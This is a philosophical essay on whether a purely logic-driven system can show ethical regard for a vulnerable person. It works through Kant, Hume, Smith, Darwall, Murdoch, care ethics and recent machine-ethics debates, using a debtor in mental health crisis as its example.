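# Whether a Purely Logical System Can Have Ethical Regard for People, and What Such Regard Requires

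## What the question asks

The question is whether a system that only processes information by formal rules can respect a person's rights, take account of her vulnerability and take her moral struggles seriously, or whether this requires something more, such as the ability to share her feelings or to have any feelings at all. It belongs to moral philosophy and to machine ethics, the branch of ethics that deals with artificial systems making moral decisions. The dispute is older than computers. Immanuel Kant grounded respect for persons in reason, David Hume traced moral judgement to feeling, and arguments about machines still tend to follow one or the other.

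Software now shapes many decisions about people in trouble. Debt collectors, for example, use AI to score accounts, choose when to contact people and work out payment plans. John McNamara, a former US consumer-finance official who now works for a company that sells such systems, described these uses in the National Law Review's *AI in Debt Collection*.

### One debtor, three questions

Suppose a woman in England owes her bank money on an overdraft and a credit card, and is receiving treatment for a mental health crisis. An automated system decides what the bank does next.

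The law gives her a specific protection, described in the UK government's *Debt Respite Scheme (Breathing Space) guidance for creditors* (2023). A mental health professional certifies that she is in crisis treatment, a debt adviser puts her details on a register, and the bank receives a notice. From the start date, the bank must stop enforcing the debt, charging her most interest and fees on it, and contacting her to ask for the money. The protection lasts until 30 days after the treatment ends. A simple program with no concept of a crisis could comply by freezing the account when the notice arrives.

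By the law's standard, the system treats her rightly. That standard concerns conduct, and automated systems can fail it badly. Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, used a faulty algorithm to demand repayment of welfare benefits. The BBC's *Robodebt* reported that the scheme affected more than half a million people and that an official inquiry found it had caused suicides.

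Does the system treat her rightly for the right reasons? Suppose the notice covers only the overdraft. The bank must then tell the debt adviser about the credit card, but it can choose whether to keep collecting that debt until a second notice arrives. Three systems might freeze the overdraft on the same day for different reasons. One freezes it because a notice came in, and will keep sending letters about the card. Another freezes it because a woman in crisis cannot cope with demands for money, which is also a reason to leave the card debt alone. A third freezes it only because ignoring a notice could leave the bank liable for her costs. The second is an example of what philosophers call responsiveness to moral reasons, which means noticing the morally relevant facts, treating them as reasons, and changing one's decision when they change.

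The credit card does not settle the matter, though, because the bank's programmers could add a rule that pauses all of a person's debts once one of them has protection, and the simplest program would then pass. Any regard for her in that arrangement seems to be the programmers'. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003) allows for this when it says that a law against torture can express respect for persons, although it adds that the one who respects is typically a conscious, rational being. Finding out what the system itself responds to requires cases that nobody wrote a rule for.

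Even a system that coped well with unforeseen cases might not care about her, her recovery or anything else. Whether it does depends largely on what "caring" means. Kriegel and Timmons point out in *The Phenomenology of Kantian Respect for Persons* that one can describe an emotion such as respect by the role it plays in a mind or by what it feels like to have it. Caring can be described in the same two ways. If it is defined by its role, it is a steady disposition to protect her interests for her sake, even when that somewhat hinders other goals, and a machine might have that. If it is defined by its feel, it requires an inner life. Caring also doesn't guarantee the rest, since a human clerk may feel dreadful for her and still freeze the wrong account.

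### What regard for her would involve

Ethical regard means giving weight to a person's rights, needs and point of view in one's decisions, for that person's sake. Most of the difficulty is in the phrase "for that person's sake". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a teenager who despises adults but behaves respectfully towards a friend's parents to get the car. The teenager behaves faultlessly without respecting the parents. The definition doesn't mention feeling, so it leaves open whether acting for someone's sake requires any.

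Regard for a person's rights takes the form of what the philosopher Stephen Darwall named recognition respect, which means treating the fact that she is a person as a limit on what one may do to her, whatever one thinks of her merits. Darwall contrasted it with appraisal respect, which is thinking well of someone's character. A bank officer who believes that a customer borrowed recklessly may have little appraisal respect for her but still owes her full recognition respect. Philosophers disagree about how much recognition respect requires. On a narrow view, it only prohibits certain acts, such as violating a person's rights, humiliating her or overriding her own decisions. Others add positive duties, such as trying to see the world from her point of view. The prohibitions are much easier to write down as rules than the positive duties are.

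Vulnerability is harder to define. *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers*, from the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, defines a vulnerable customer as someone whose circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm, particularly when a firm does not take proper care. It treats vulnerability as a spectrum of risk, but administrative systems tend to store it as a flag that is either on or off. The Robodebt Royal Commission, the inquiry into the Australian scheme, made a recommendation about engagement before anyone removes a "vulnerability indicator" from a file. Regard for a vulnerable person would include noticing the trouble, which someone has to do before the flag can be set.

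Suppose the woman could clear her arrears by no longer sending money to her father, who depends on it, and she does not know whether she should. A scoring program may count the money she sends him as income available for repayment. Someone who respected her moral struggle would treat it as a real question that is hers to answer. They would also see that she may rightly regret what either choice leaves undone, which philosophers call a moral remainder.

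### Three meanings of "logic-driven"

People who call a machine purely logical may mean that it runs on logic circuits. Every digital computer does, including the one in a cash machine. This is no better a guide to how the machine treats people than the chemistry of neurons is to whether someone is kind.

They may mean instead that the system decides by explicit rules. Someone has written down premises, and the decision follows from them by formal steps:

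- If a notice covers a debt and the protection has not ended, the bank may not enforce that debt.
- A notice covers the overdraft.
- The protection has not ended.
- Therefore the bank may not enforce the overdraft.

Anyone can inspect each line, and anyone who changes a premise can work out in advance what will happen to the conclusion.

Calling a system "purely logical" may also mean that reasoning alone moves it to act, without any desire or emotion. This is a claim about motives, and it could in principle be true of a human being. Kant and Hume disagreed about whether it ever is.

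A logic-driven system in the strict sense combines the last two meanings. Its decisions follow from explicit premises by formal rules, and feeling plays no part in them.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are logical in the circuit sense but not clearly in any other. Engineers don't give them axioms but train them on a large body of human writing, first to predict how a text continues and then to answer in ways that people or other programs rate highly. What a model has learned about promises or cruelty is spread across billions of numbers, none of which states a rule such as "one may not harass the sick". Joshua May, a philosopher who worked with Google DeepMind researchers on how to test models' moral abilities, discussed one set of tests in UAB Reporter (2026). Models gave different and sometimes opposite answers to the same moral question depending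 on whether the prompt offered multiple choices or asked for a brief open reply. A system that derived its verdicts from fixed moral premises would not do that, unless those premises made the verdict depend on the question's format.

A language model closely resembles a rule-follower when it reads a written policy and applies it line by line. But "reasoning alone" doesn't describe it well, because the text it was trained on is full of pity, guilt and resentment, and those patterns affect its output whether or not it feels anything. So a proof about what rule-based reasoners can do does not automatically apply to a chatbot, and a chatbot's lapses are not evidence against such reasoners.

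### The capacities in dispute

Three different abilities are called empathy. Perspective-taking, or cognitive empathy, is working out what another person believes, wants or feels, without necessarily feeling it too. A shop assistant uses it when she sees a customer glance at a price tag, guesses that the coat costs too much and brings out a cheaper one. A con artist also uses it to choose a victim. Affective empathy is feeling something like what another person feels because they feel it, as when a friend starts to cry and one's own throat tightens. Empathic concern is the motive to protect or help someone, whether or not one shares the feeling. A father has it when he sits up with a child who is frightened by thunder, even though he isn't frightened himself.

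A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) gives the example of seeing a square, which is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Sentience is the narrower capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as the pain of touching a hot stove. In philosophy, a "zombie" is an imagined being that works exactly as a human does but has no experience, so it would scream and pull its hand off the stove without feeling pain.

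The woman's bank might need only some of these. Perspective-taking would help its system recognise that a short, confused message comes from someone who is unwell. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, James Moor (2009) accepted that robots without empathy would sometimes overlook human needs, and suggested compensating with a database of those needs and the behaviour that signals them. The robot would then understand people by inference, which is perspective-taking without affective empathy. The proposal leaves open where the robot's concern for people would come from.

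### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

Moor is better known for a scale that writers on machine ethics still use to specify how much moral capacity they claim a system has.

The lowest category is ethical impact agents, whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Moor's example is a digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, usually for safety or security. Examples are an aircraft's ground-proximity alarm and a cash machine that pays out the right amount. Explicit ethical agents can identify and process ethical information in a variety of situations and work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor had to take his example of these from fiction, using Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three laws before they act. Full ethical agents can do all this and also have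 consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about things). Normal adult humans are the standard example.

The program that freezes an account when a notice arrives is an implicit agent. A program that worked out for itself that it should also leave the credit card alone would be closer to an explicit agent.

Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Moral Agents*, doubts that watches and cash machines are agents at all, since whatever is good or bad about them comes from their users and designers. Explicit agents raise a more serious problem. Moor held that they act from ethics and not merely according to it, so they must have the right reasons as well as the right conduct. Yet in an earlier version of the essay, Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, had required only that such an agent have general principles "or at least act as if it had"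 them, which an agent could satisfy by conduct alone. Moor dropped the phrase two years later, but it was still difficult to tell from outside whether an agent had principles or only acted as if it did.

Moor argued that explicit agents need no consciousness by comparing them with a chess program, which plays well without being conscious because it gets adequate information and processes it properly. The comparison works for conduct, but it cannot support the whole argument. Regard for a person depends partly on what lies behind the act, while a good chess move is good whatever lies behind it. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) rejects the gap between explicit and full agents, arguing that nothing can act for moral reasons without sentience. Semler argues that a being with no consciousness could act for such reasons.

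### What each kind of evidence can show

Philosophical argument can show whether one thing requires another, such as whether acting for someone's sake requires feeling, but not what any particular machine has inside it.

Researchers who write a moral theory as computer logic learn exactly what follows from the stated premises and whether two duties contradict each other. This doesn't show whether the premises are right, or whether a system would recognise a woman's muddled phone call as a case that falls under them.

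Studies of people who lack one capacity, such as affective empathy, can show whether humans are able to treat others decently without it. But these people have bodies, upbringings and most of the other capacities, any of which might compensate for the missing one. The findings therefore may not apply to a machine that has none of these.

Experiments measure well what language models produce. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reports that leading models, asked to list what matters in a moral case, cover 83 to 89 per cent of the considerations that human writers list. That is strong evidence that the models can spot what is relevant, but weaker evidence about why they reach their verdicts. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy, Guyot and colleagues (2025) draw a comparison with a system that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematical questions. Such a system would reproduce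 people's common mistakes and need not understand any mathematics. Researchers can also look inside a model for the causes of its answers, but according to *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), such methods cannot yet confirm that a verdict rests on the morally important considerations.

People know best whether they felt heard or shamed, but they cannot see what produced the words. Help Net Security's *Consumers feel less judged by AI debt collectors* (2026) describes a study in which people in 11 European countries read a script of a debt-collection call handled by either a human or an AI assistant. Both calls ended in an agreement to pay by monthly instalments. Readers found the human fairer and more empathetic than the AI, but also felt more judged. They were reacting to a page of dialogue about a pair of headphones, and someone who is really behind on her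 debts might react differently.

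## Whether moral regard comes from reason or from feeling

Whether acting for someone's sake requires feeling depends partly on where moral regard comes from. A system that only reasons might have moral regard if it comes from reason, but could at best copy the behaviour of those who have it if it grows out of feeling. Most accounts since Kant and Hume draw on both answers.

### Kant's two tests

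Kant argues in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that moral requirements, such as the rule against lying, must hold for every being that can reason, human or not. He says that a rule based on feelings humans happen to have could not do this, because it would not bind a rational being that lacked them. His theory allows, more than most do, that a reasoner without feelings could be moral.

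Kant's supreme principle, the categorical imperative, applies to maxims, the principles on which people act. The universal law formula says to act only on a maxim that one can at the same time will to become a universal law. Kant illustrates it with a man who needs money and considers borrowing it by promising to repay, though he knows he never will. To test his maxim, the man imagines that everyone in need does the same. Lenders would then stop believing such promises, and nobody could borrow by making one. The maxim defeats itself once everyone follows it, so he may not act on it.

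Other maxims fail in a different way. A comfortable man decides never to harm anyone and never to help anyone. Kant admits that the human race could survive if everybody lived like that, but the man cannot will such a world, because he may one day need other people's love and sympathy. This version of the test relies on the needs of whoever takes it. Kant assumes that every being with duties also wants to be happy. That is a safe assumption about humans, but a machine that will never be ill, poor or lonely could apparently will a world without help and not contradict itself.

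The humanity formula avoids this problem. It requires treating humanity, in oneself and in everyone else, always as an end and never merely as a means, where "humanity" is the capacity to set goals and pursue them by reason. The false promise is still wrong, but now because it wrongs the lender, who cannot agree to a plan that works only if he doesn't know about it. A bank that threatened a debtor with a court case it had no right to bring would wrong her in the same way. Kant says that anyone who treats another person as an end must also adopt that person's goals as far as possible. This duty depends on the needs of the person being helped, not the helper's, so it could apply to a machine that has no needs.

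Researchers have since written versions of both formulas as computer logic, but applying the formulas takes more than deduction. According to Kant, people need judgement sharpened by experience to tell which cases a moral law covers. Someone has to notice that a letter amounts to a threat, or that the debtor most wants to go on supporting her father.

### Respect as a feeling that reason produces

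Kant also cared about why people act. His shopkeeper charges everyone the same price, even a child, because it is good for business. The shopkeeper resembles the system that froze an overdraft only to avoid liability. Kant also denies moral worth to people who help because they enjoy making others happy. He thinks they deserve praise, but they are following an inclination that only happens to agree with duty. He then imagines a man who is cold by temperament and unmoved by suffering, but who helps because it is his duty. Kant thinks this man has a higher worth than a good nature could give him.

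The cold man lacks affective empathy, but he still has some feeling, because acting from duty means acting from respect (*Achtung* in German), which Kant calls a feeling. Kant expected readers to complain that he was secretly basing a theory about reason on an obscure feeling. He answered that other feelings come from the things that affect us and amount to attraction or fear, while respect comes from our own thought of the moral law. Recognising the law produces respect, and the law's authority does not depend on this feeling.

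In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant describes how the feeling of respect arises. People tend to put their own wishes first, and even to treat them as a rule for everybody. Someone who compares this attitude with the moral law finds that the attitude has no authority, which is humiliating and therefore unpleasant. But her self-importance was also an obstacle to acting well, and Kant counts removing an obstacle as a positive help, so the same experience also has an elevating side, which is respect.

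A debt collector might experience something like this when he is about to make one more call to meet his target and then thinks of what he morally owes the woman he would be calling. The target seems less important to him, and he puts the phone down. He can do this without feeling any warmth towards her.

Kant uses the word "respect" for more than one attitude. In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, he writes that his mind bows before a humble, plain man of upright character, however high he holds his own head. In Darwall's terms, this is appraisal respect, while the humanity formula requires recognition respect.

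### A will that needs no commands

All this seems to make feeling necessary, except for one kind of being that Kant describes. A "holy will", such as God's, is perfectly good, and nothing in it competes with reason. The moral law applies to it as much as to anyone, but it needs no commands, because "ought" only makes sense for a being that might do otherwise. In the *Critique*, Kant adds that such a being feels no respect. Respect is an effect on a being's sensibility, meaning its openness to sensation and desire, and the moral law has nothing to humble in a being without desires that could conflict with it.

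On Kant's account, then, moral goodness involves feeling only for beings with competing inclinations. Goy, in *Immanuel Kant on the Moral Feeling of Respect*, calls the feeling indispensable to the morality of an action. That fits what Kant writes about humans, but it cannot hold for every rational being, because a holy will can be moral without the feeling. Bagnoli (2025), in *Kant's Empowering Conception of Hybrid agency*, gives a better account, on which the same standards apply to all rational beings and embodied ones feel their authority. Some interpreters think the feeling moves people to act, while others think that recognising the law moves them and the feeling merely follows.

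Having no inclinations is not enough to make a logic-driven system a holy will. Kant holds that everything in nature behaves according to laws, but only a being that acts on its idea of a law has a will. A program that freezes an account when a notice arrives behaves according to a rule, as a falling stone does, but that does not give it a will. Kant also requires a moral being to give the law to itself, which he calls autonomy, whereas a bank's programmers choose the rules that its system follows. He would probably reject such a system as a moral being because it has no will, and its lack of feeling would matter little.

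A system might also fit neither of Kant's two cases. A holy will has no motives that compete with duty, while a human has such motives and also feels respect for the moral law, which checks them. A debt-collection system built to maximise repayments has a goal that can conflict with duty but no feeling that could check it. Something else would have to check it, such as a rule that always puts the debtor's rights above the repayment target.

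Kant probably would not accept the substitute, because his later *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) lists moral feeling among the conditions for having obligations at all. Paytas (2015), in *Rational Beings with Emotional Needs*, explains moral feeling as the capacity to feel constrained by one's own moral judgement, and concludes that a being without it would not be a free moral agent. If so, a fallible machine without feelings would have no duties, however well its priorities worked. But Kant was describing human beings, and other beings may be able to be constrained by their moral judgement without feeling it.

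### Hume's case against reason alone

Kant would later say that reason alone can move people to act, but Hume had already denied it. *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), argues that the motive has to come from a desire or an aversion, and that reasoning only directs it. Hume says people reason about relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and about causes and effects. The first kind of reasoning moves nobody by itself. A merchant adds up an account because he wants to know what it will take to pay his debt. The second kind helps people get what they want, but if they care about neither the cause nor the effect, learning that one leads to the other won't move them.

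Hume infers that reason cannot hold a passion back either, since only an opposing impulse could. He therefore calls reason "the slave of the passions". A passion, unlike a belief, does not represent anything, so it cannot be false. One can call it unreasonable only when it rests on a mistaken belief or leads someone to choose means that won't work. Hume therefore holds that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

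Suppose the bank's system correctly infers that another letter will make the woman more ill. The inference will not affect what the system does unless the system also treats her illness as a reason to stop. A logic-driven system does this through a premise, which people put there because they wanted a certain result. On Hume's view, the passions behind the decision belong to those people, and so does any regard for her.

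It is less clear that the push must be felt. Hume traces it to the prospect of pain or pleasure, which suggests that it requires sentience. But he also describes "calm" passions, such as benevolence and kindness to children, which disturb the mind so little that people mistake them for reason. People know these passions more by their effects than by how they feel. If a motive can be almost imperceptible and still lead people to act, perhaps the feeling is not what makes them act. Bagnoli's *Introduction* to a volume on morality and the emotions describes modern Humeans who liken emotions to desires because emotions can motivate. A machine with a steady goal of protecting people might have everything that Hume's argument requires of a motive, though he probably would not have called that goal a passion.

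The philosopher Christine Korsgaard, in "Skepticism about Practical Reason" (1986), argues that the dispute depends on what counts as reasoning. Hume assumes that reasoning only discovers relations and causes. If people can also reason about which goals to adopt, as Kant's formulas are meant to let them, then their conclusions could move a rational person directly. Hume's argument doesn't rule this out, but Kant writes that human reason is entirely incapable of explaining how pure reason could be practical, and that people must presuppose it when they act. That may satisfy someone deciding what to do, but an engineer can't build a system from it.

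### How one person's feeling reaches another

Hume explained much of moral judgement by sympathy, a process that carries feelings from one person to another and is distinct from pity. Elsewhere in the *Treatise* he describes how it works. I notice signs of your distress in your face and voice and form an idea of it. Because you resemble me, the idea grows more vivid until it becomes the feeling itself, and this effect is stronger if you are close to me. Hume compared people to strings tuned alike, where the movement of one passes to the rest. Sympathy makes people feel more for those near them, and Hume thought they correct for this by judging from a general point of view.

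A machine could begin this process by working out from the woman's message that she is afraid, which is perspective-taking, but its idea of her fear would never turn into fear. Her fear would remain one more fact about her unless the system already had a goal of protecting her. Hume's benevolence could supply such a goal in a human, so the absence of shared feeling would not rule out concern altogether, but it would remove the usual way a stranger's troubles come to matter to someone.

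Hume's friend Adam Smith gave imagination a larger role. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), he points out that even if our own brother is on the rack, we cannot feel what he feels. We imagine ourselves in his place and respond to what we imagine. This lets us feel for someone who isn't distressed. Smith's example is a man who has lost his reason and laughs and sings, unaware of his misery. Similarly, a debtor in a manic episode might cheerfully agree to a repayment plan that would ruin her, and a collector who merely came to share her mood would let her sign it.

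People can turn the same exercise on themselves by imagining how Smith's "impartial spectator", a fair and well-informed observer with nothing at stake, would see their conduct. Smith describes a man who would lie awake all night if he were going to lose his little finger the next day, but would sleep soundly after hearing that an earthquake had destroyed China. Yet the man would not sacrifice all those lives to save his finger. Smith thinks benevolence is too weak to explain this, and that the explanation is reason, principle and conscience. His view is therefore closer to Kant's than it looks. The Kant scholar Hildebrand argues in *Feeling, cognition, and the eighteenth-century context of Kantian sympathy* that Kant adapted central features of Smith's account.

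A system without feelings could try to predict what an impartial spectator would approve of, much as someone with no sense of smell can learn from others which foods go off and how quickly. The predictions might be good enough for the system to treat people well. But for Smith, approving of a reaction means imagining the other person's situation and finding that one shares the reaction, so the system would get its standard from beings that feel.

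### Answering to another person's claim

In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), Darwall imagines that someone is standing on your foot. You could try to make him see that your pain is bad, which would give him a reason to reduce pain wherever he finds it. Or you could demand that he move. His reason would then depend on your authority to make that demand, and he would have to answer to you if he ignored it. On this view, respecting people partly means accepting that they can hold you accountable.

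Suppose the woman writes to the bank and tells it to stop phoning her at work. A system might take this as a sign of distress, or as evidence that phone calls no longer get her to pay. In either case, it might stop calling without treating her as someone entitled to make demands. To treat her that way, it would have to give her request weight because she had the right to make it.

None of this requires sharing her distress. Pity can even get in the way, because an official who feels sorry for her may start deciding on her behalf whether she should support her father. Darwall separates care, which concerns a person's welfare, from respect, which concerns her authority over her own life.

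Feeling becomes relevant again when we consider accountability. Darwall builds on P. F. Strawson's "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), which argues that people hold one another responsible through attitudes such as resentment, indignation and guilt. A system without feelings could admit a mistake, correct it and avoid repeating it. That would give the woman most of what she could use, though someone who thinks of guilt as painful will say that it is not guilt. She also has a practical problem if it makes no sense to blame the system, because her claim is then against the bank, which only uses the system to answer her.

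### Attention and dependence

The philosopher Iris Murdoch thought that moral philosophers began their accounts of morality too late, at the moment of choice. In *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), she describes a mother who finds her son's wife unpolished and tiresomely juvenile but always behaves beautifully towards her. Murdoch supposes that the young woman has since emigrated or died, so that only the mother's view of her can change. The mother suspects herself of snobbery and jealousy, makes herself look again, and gradually comes to see her daughter-in-law as spontaneous and refreshingly simple. Murdoch insists that the mother has done something morally important, even though her conduct was faultless all along.

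Murdoch called this "attention", a term she took from the French philosopher Simone Weil, and described it as a just and loving gaze at an individual. Bagnoli presents her as opposing theories that reduce action to outward performance. If Murdoch is right, good conduct can never fully establish that someone has regard for a person. Attention also affects which principle a person thinks of applying. A collector who sees a frightened woman looks up a different rule from one who sees an evasive customer. This is a matter of moral salience, or which features of a situation stand out as morally important.

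A system can revise its description of a person when it gets new facts, and it has no jealousy to overcome. But the mother looks again without any new facts, because she distrusts her own motives. A machine would need a comparable reason to doubt its picture of a person it was already treating correctly. It is hard to say whether it would also need to feel love. In an earlier essay, "The Sublime and the Good" (1959), Murdoch called love "the extremely difficult realisation that something other than oneself is real", which sounds more like an achievement of understanding than a warm feeling.

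Care ethics, which treats looking after people as the centre of morality, grew out of the psychologist Carol Gilligan's *In a Different Voice* (1982). Gilligan discusses two eleven-year-olds, Jake and Amy, whom researchers asked whether a man should steal a drug he cannot afford for his dying wife. Jake weighed life against property and compared the question to a maths problem "with humans". Amy wondered whether the husband and the chemist could talk it over, and what would happen to the wife if her husband went to prison. Jake scored higher on the standard scale of moral development at the time. Gilligan thought the scale did not capture Amy's understanding that the people involved depended on one another.

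Later care ethicists objected that moral theories tend to assume that people are independent adults, although everyone starts life dependent and most people end it that way. The philosopher Eva Kittay wrote *Love's Labor* (1999) as the mother of a daughter with severe cognitive disabilities, who could not have argued for her own claims. According to the encyclopedia entry *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, Kant thought people deserve equal respect because each has self-governing reason. That reasoning makes it harder to justify protecting someone in a crisis, when she may not be able to reason well. Kantians can reply that she still has the capacity to reason, but this reply is weaker for people who never develop it. Care ethicists consider a person's need sufficient reason to protect them, whether or not they can reason.

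Care ethicists differ on the role of feeling. Nel Noddings, in *Caring* (1984), requires "engrossment", in which the carer takes in the other person's reality and becomes ready to act for that person's ends. Joan Tronto, in *Moral Boundaries* (1993), asks for attentiveness to need, willingness to take responsibility, competence, and responsiveness to how the person receives the help. A system that noticed the woman's confusion, arranged a pause and checked whether it had helped would meet much of Tronto's list, although responsibility is as difficult for the system here as on Darwall's account.

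### The visitor who came out of duty

Michael Stocker gave the best-known test case in "The Schizophrenia of Modern Ethical Theories" (1976). In it, you are in hospital, bored and restless after a long illness, and a friend visits. When you thank him warmly for crossing town, he says he is only doing his duty. You take this for modesty until you realise he means it. He has done nothing wrong, but most people would feel let down because he did not come for their sake.

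Hildebrand, in *Compassionate and Cognitively Diverse* (2024), defends the Kantian view that virtue need not include warm feeling. He reads Kantian compassion as an understanding of what makes another person suffer or flourish, together with a commitment to act for her good. Shared feeling can help with this, but it can also mislead. In the novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, the jurors' sympathy for a white accuser helps convict an innocent black man. Feelings can also fade when a dying friend's needs become a burden, and then commitment often keeps people visiting. Hildebrand adds that nobody fully controls what they feel, so a virtue that required certain feelings would depend partly on luck. He thinks such a requirement would also exclude autistic people, whose moral agency the philosopher Jeanette Kennett had defended earlier.

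Followers of Aristotle reply that the visitor has only self-control, since a virtuous friend would want to come. Hildebrand grants that a friend who came only out of duty would be odd and that a life without affection is impoverished, but he denies that the impoverishment is moral.

Kantians have a better reply: the visitor has misunderstood his duty. Baron and Fahmy, in *Beneficence and Other Duties of Love in The Metaphysics of Morals*, explain that Kant's duties of love are primarily duties to adopt certain ends, not to perform certain kinds of action. To fulfill such a duty, the visitor must make his friend's happiness one of his own goals, and crossing town to discharge an obligation doesn't achieve that. If he had adopted that goal, "I didn't want you to be stuck in here alone" would have been an honest answer, whether or not he felt any warmth. A system that pauses the letters to the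 woman only because a rule requires it is in the same position as the visitor. It would avoid that position by pausing them because of what they do to her, even if it felt nothing.

A visit made with the right goal may still comfort no one. Kant thought that people should cultivate sympathetic feelings, and told them not to shun sickrooms or debtors' prisons to avoid painful feelings. Some scholars think this is because sympathy provides a motive when duty proves too weak, and others because it shows people what help is needed. Paytas objects that on either explanation a perfectly virtuous person would have little use for sympathy. He argues instead that sympathy can be part of what a person in need needs from others. A woman whose husband has just died may be grateful to a neighbour who brings a meal strictly out of duty, but if everyone who came were like that, she would still have no one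 to share her grief.

On this reading, the duty to use sympathy applies only to those who have some, so a machine without feelings would not violate it. The machine would be unable to give one kind of help, though it could still produce sympathetic words. Paytas assumes that the widow would easily notice the missing feeling, but this is less certain when she has only fluent text to judge by. If she took the words for shared grief and found comfort in them, the comfort would depend on her not knowing what produced them, much as Kant's borrower took advantage of what the lender did not know.

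Stocker's example also gets much of its force from friendship. Few patients would mind learning that the night nurse came because it was her job, as long as she paid attention to them. A bank is not the woman's friend either. She mostly needs it to honour her rights, give her time and understand her situation. For these purposes, the visitor's lack of warmth matters much less than his reason for coming.

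### The capacities each account requires

Hume and Smith derive moral regard from feeling. The others give feeling a smaller or more disputed role, but each adds a requirement that reasoning alone may not meet.

| Account | Reasoning | Perspective-taking | Feeling | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kant | Central: tests maxims | Needed to judge what others could agree to and how to help them | Respect, in beings whose inclinations can resist reason | A will that gives itself the law |
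| Hume | Finds causes and means, but supplies no motive | Needed to read the signs of another's feelings | Central: a passion to supply the motive, and sympathy to carry feelings between people | A general point of view to correct for closeness |
| Smith | Helps to correct for self-interest | Central: imagining oneself in the other's situation | Central: the response to what one imagines | The view of an impartial spectator |
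| Darwall | Central: recognises valid claims | Needed to understand a demand from the other side | Disputed: guilt and resentment play a part in accountability | Being answerable to the other person |
| Murdoch | Comes after seeing the person accurately | Central | Love, which may be closer to understanding than to warmth | Readiness to doubt one's own picture of someone |
| Care ethics | Secondary to noticing and meeting needs | Central | More important for Noddings than for Tronto | Responsibility, competence and attention to how the person receives the help |

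## Whether an agent that feels nothing can understand or value

Hume held that nobody acts without a passion. Véliz, who calls her view Humean, concludes that a machine without feelings cannot be a moral agent, meaning something that can act for moral reasons and answer for what it does. Having regard for a person is one way of acting for moral reasons, so on her view such a machine could have no regard for anyone. Semler disagrees, arguing that a machine without feelings could be a moral agent.

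### The moral zombie argument

Véliz adapts the philosophers' zombie to morality. Her moral zombie gives to charity, stands up for vulnerable people and sometimes betrays a friend, but it has never felt pain, guilt or sympathy. Véliz accepts that people can imagine such a creature. She denies that they can coherently imagine it as a moral agent. Her argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Nothing can understand what it is to inflict pain unless it knows from experience what pain is like.
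2. Nothing can be morally responsible without that understanding.
3. Nothing can value anything unless it can feel.
4. Nothing can act for moral reasons unless it values something.
5. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does.
6. Therefore nothing that cannot feel is a moral agent.

Premises 1 and 2 are about understanding, and premises 3 and 4 are about valuing. Either pair, together with premise 5, is enough for the conclusion, so a critic who accepts premise 5 has to find a fault in each pair.

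Véliz illustrates the argument with a robot that sees someone struggling with heavy groceries and offers to carry them, as a kind neighbour would. She says the person's struggle is an instruction to the robot and not a reason, because a reason is something that matters to whoever acts on it. The robot has no desire to spare anyone aching arms and doesn't know what they feel like.

Her real-world example is software that finds customers for expensive, low-quality American colleges. It looks for people in the poorest postcodes who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans, or whose searches suggest they are worried about post-traumatic stress. A human recruiter might grow ashamed of this work and resign, but the software cannot question the goal its owners gave it.

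That software feels nothing, but it is also very simple, and the example doesn't show which of these is the problem. Véliz wrote in 2021 that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons. Chatbots now change their answers when a user points out something they missed, and they refuse some requests on moral grounds. They may still not treat what the user tells them as a reason, but their behaviour no longer shows this, so Véliz would have to argue for it from her claims about feeling.

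She answers the objection that machines merely aren't clever enough yet by arguing that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. A brilliant machine might care nothing for anyone, while even a chess program could switch itself off in protest if it were morally opposed to chess and able to act on that. This is a good reason to doubt that intelligence brings moral motives with it, but it doesn't show that feeling supplies them.

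Véliz also argues that rules can't anticipate every case. A programmer who wants a system not to make people suffer might tell it never to make them cry, and the system would then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer can add an exception for vaccinations, but eventually a case will come up that nobody thought of. This is a serious problem for a logic-driven system, because somebody has to write its premises in advance. Semler, responding to three other philosophers who make similar arguments, says the problem lies in how people program machines and has nothing to do with consciousness. A system that learned from examples might handle the unforeseen case without feeling anything.

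### Morality without a mind

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders took the opposite position to Véliz in "On the Morality of Artificial Agents" (2004). They count something as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside prompt, and can change the rules for doing so. It is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. They called this "mind-less morality". Companies can qualify, and so could a spam filter that learns from experience and blocks a hospital's letter to a patient.

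Floridi and Sanders separate accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for any harm it causes, but responsible only if it also had the relevant intentions. People can therefore correct or delete a harmful program without deciding whether it meant harm.

Véliz objects that identifying something as a moral agent already means treating it as a fit target for praise and blame. She also worries that if people blame the program, those who designed, commissioned and were supposed to supervise it may escape blame. Nor could anyone really punish the program, since locking a robot in a cell is only for show if the robot doesn't value its freedom.

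Much of this disagreement is about what "agent" means. Floridi and Sanders's definition is useful for deciding which systems to watch and which to switch off, but a system could meet it without having any reasons for what it does. The spam filter has no regard for the patient, even when it lets her letter through. Semler considers such definitions highly revisionary and tries to show that a machine without consciousness could meet a stricter one.

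### Acting without feeling

Semler imagines philosophers helping engineers to build a robot that is a moral agent without giving it subjective experience. The robot may have access consciousness, which means that information in one part of it is available for reasoning, memory and action elsewhere. Semler then asks whether the robot could have each of four capacities that a moral agent needs.

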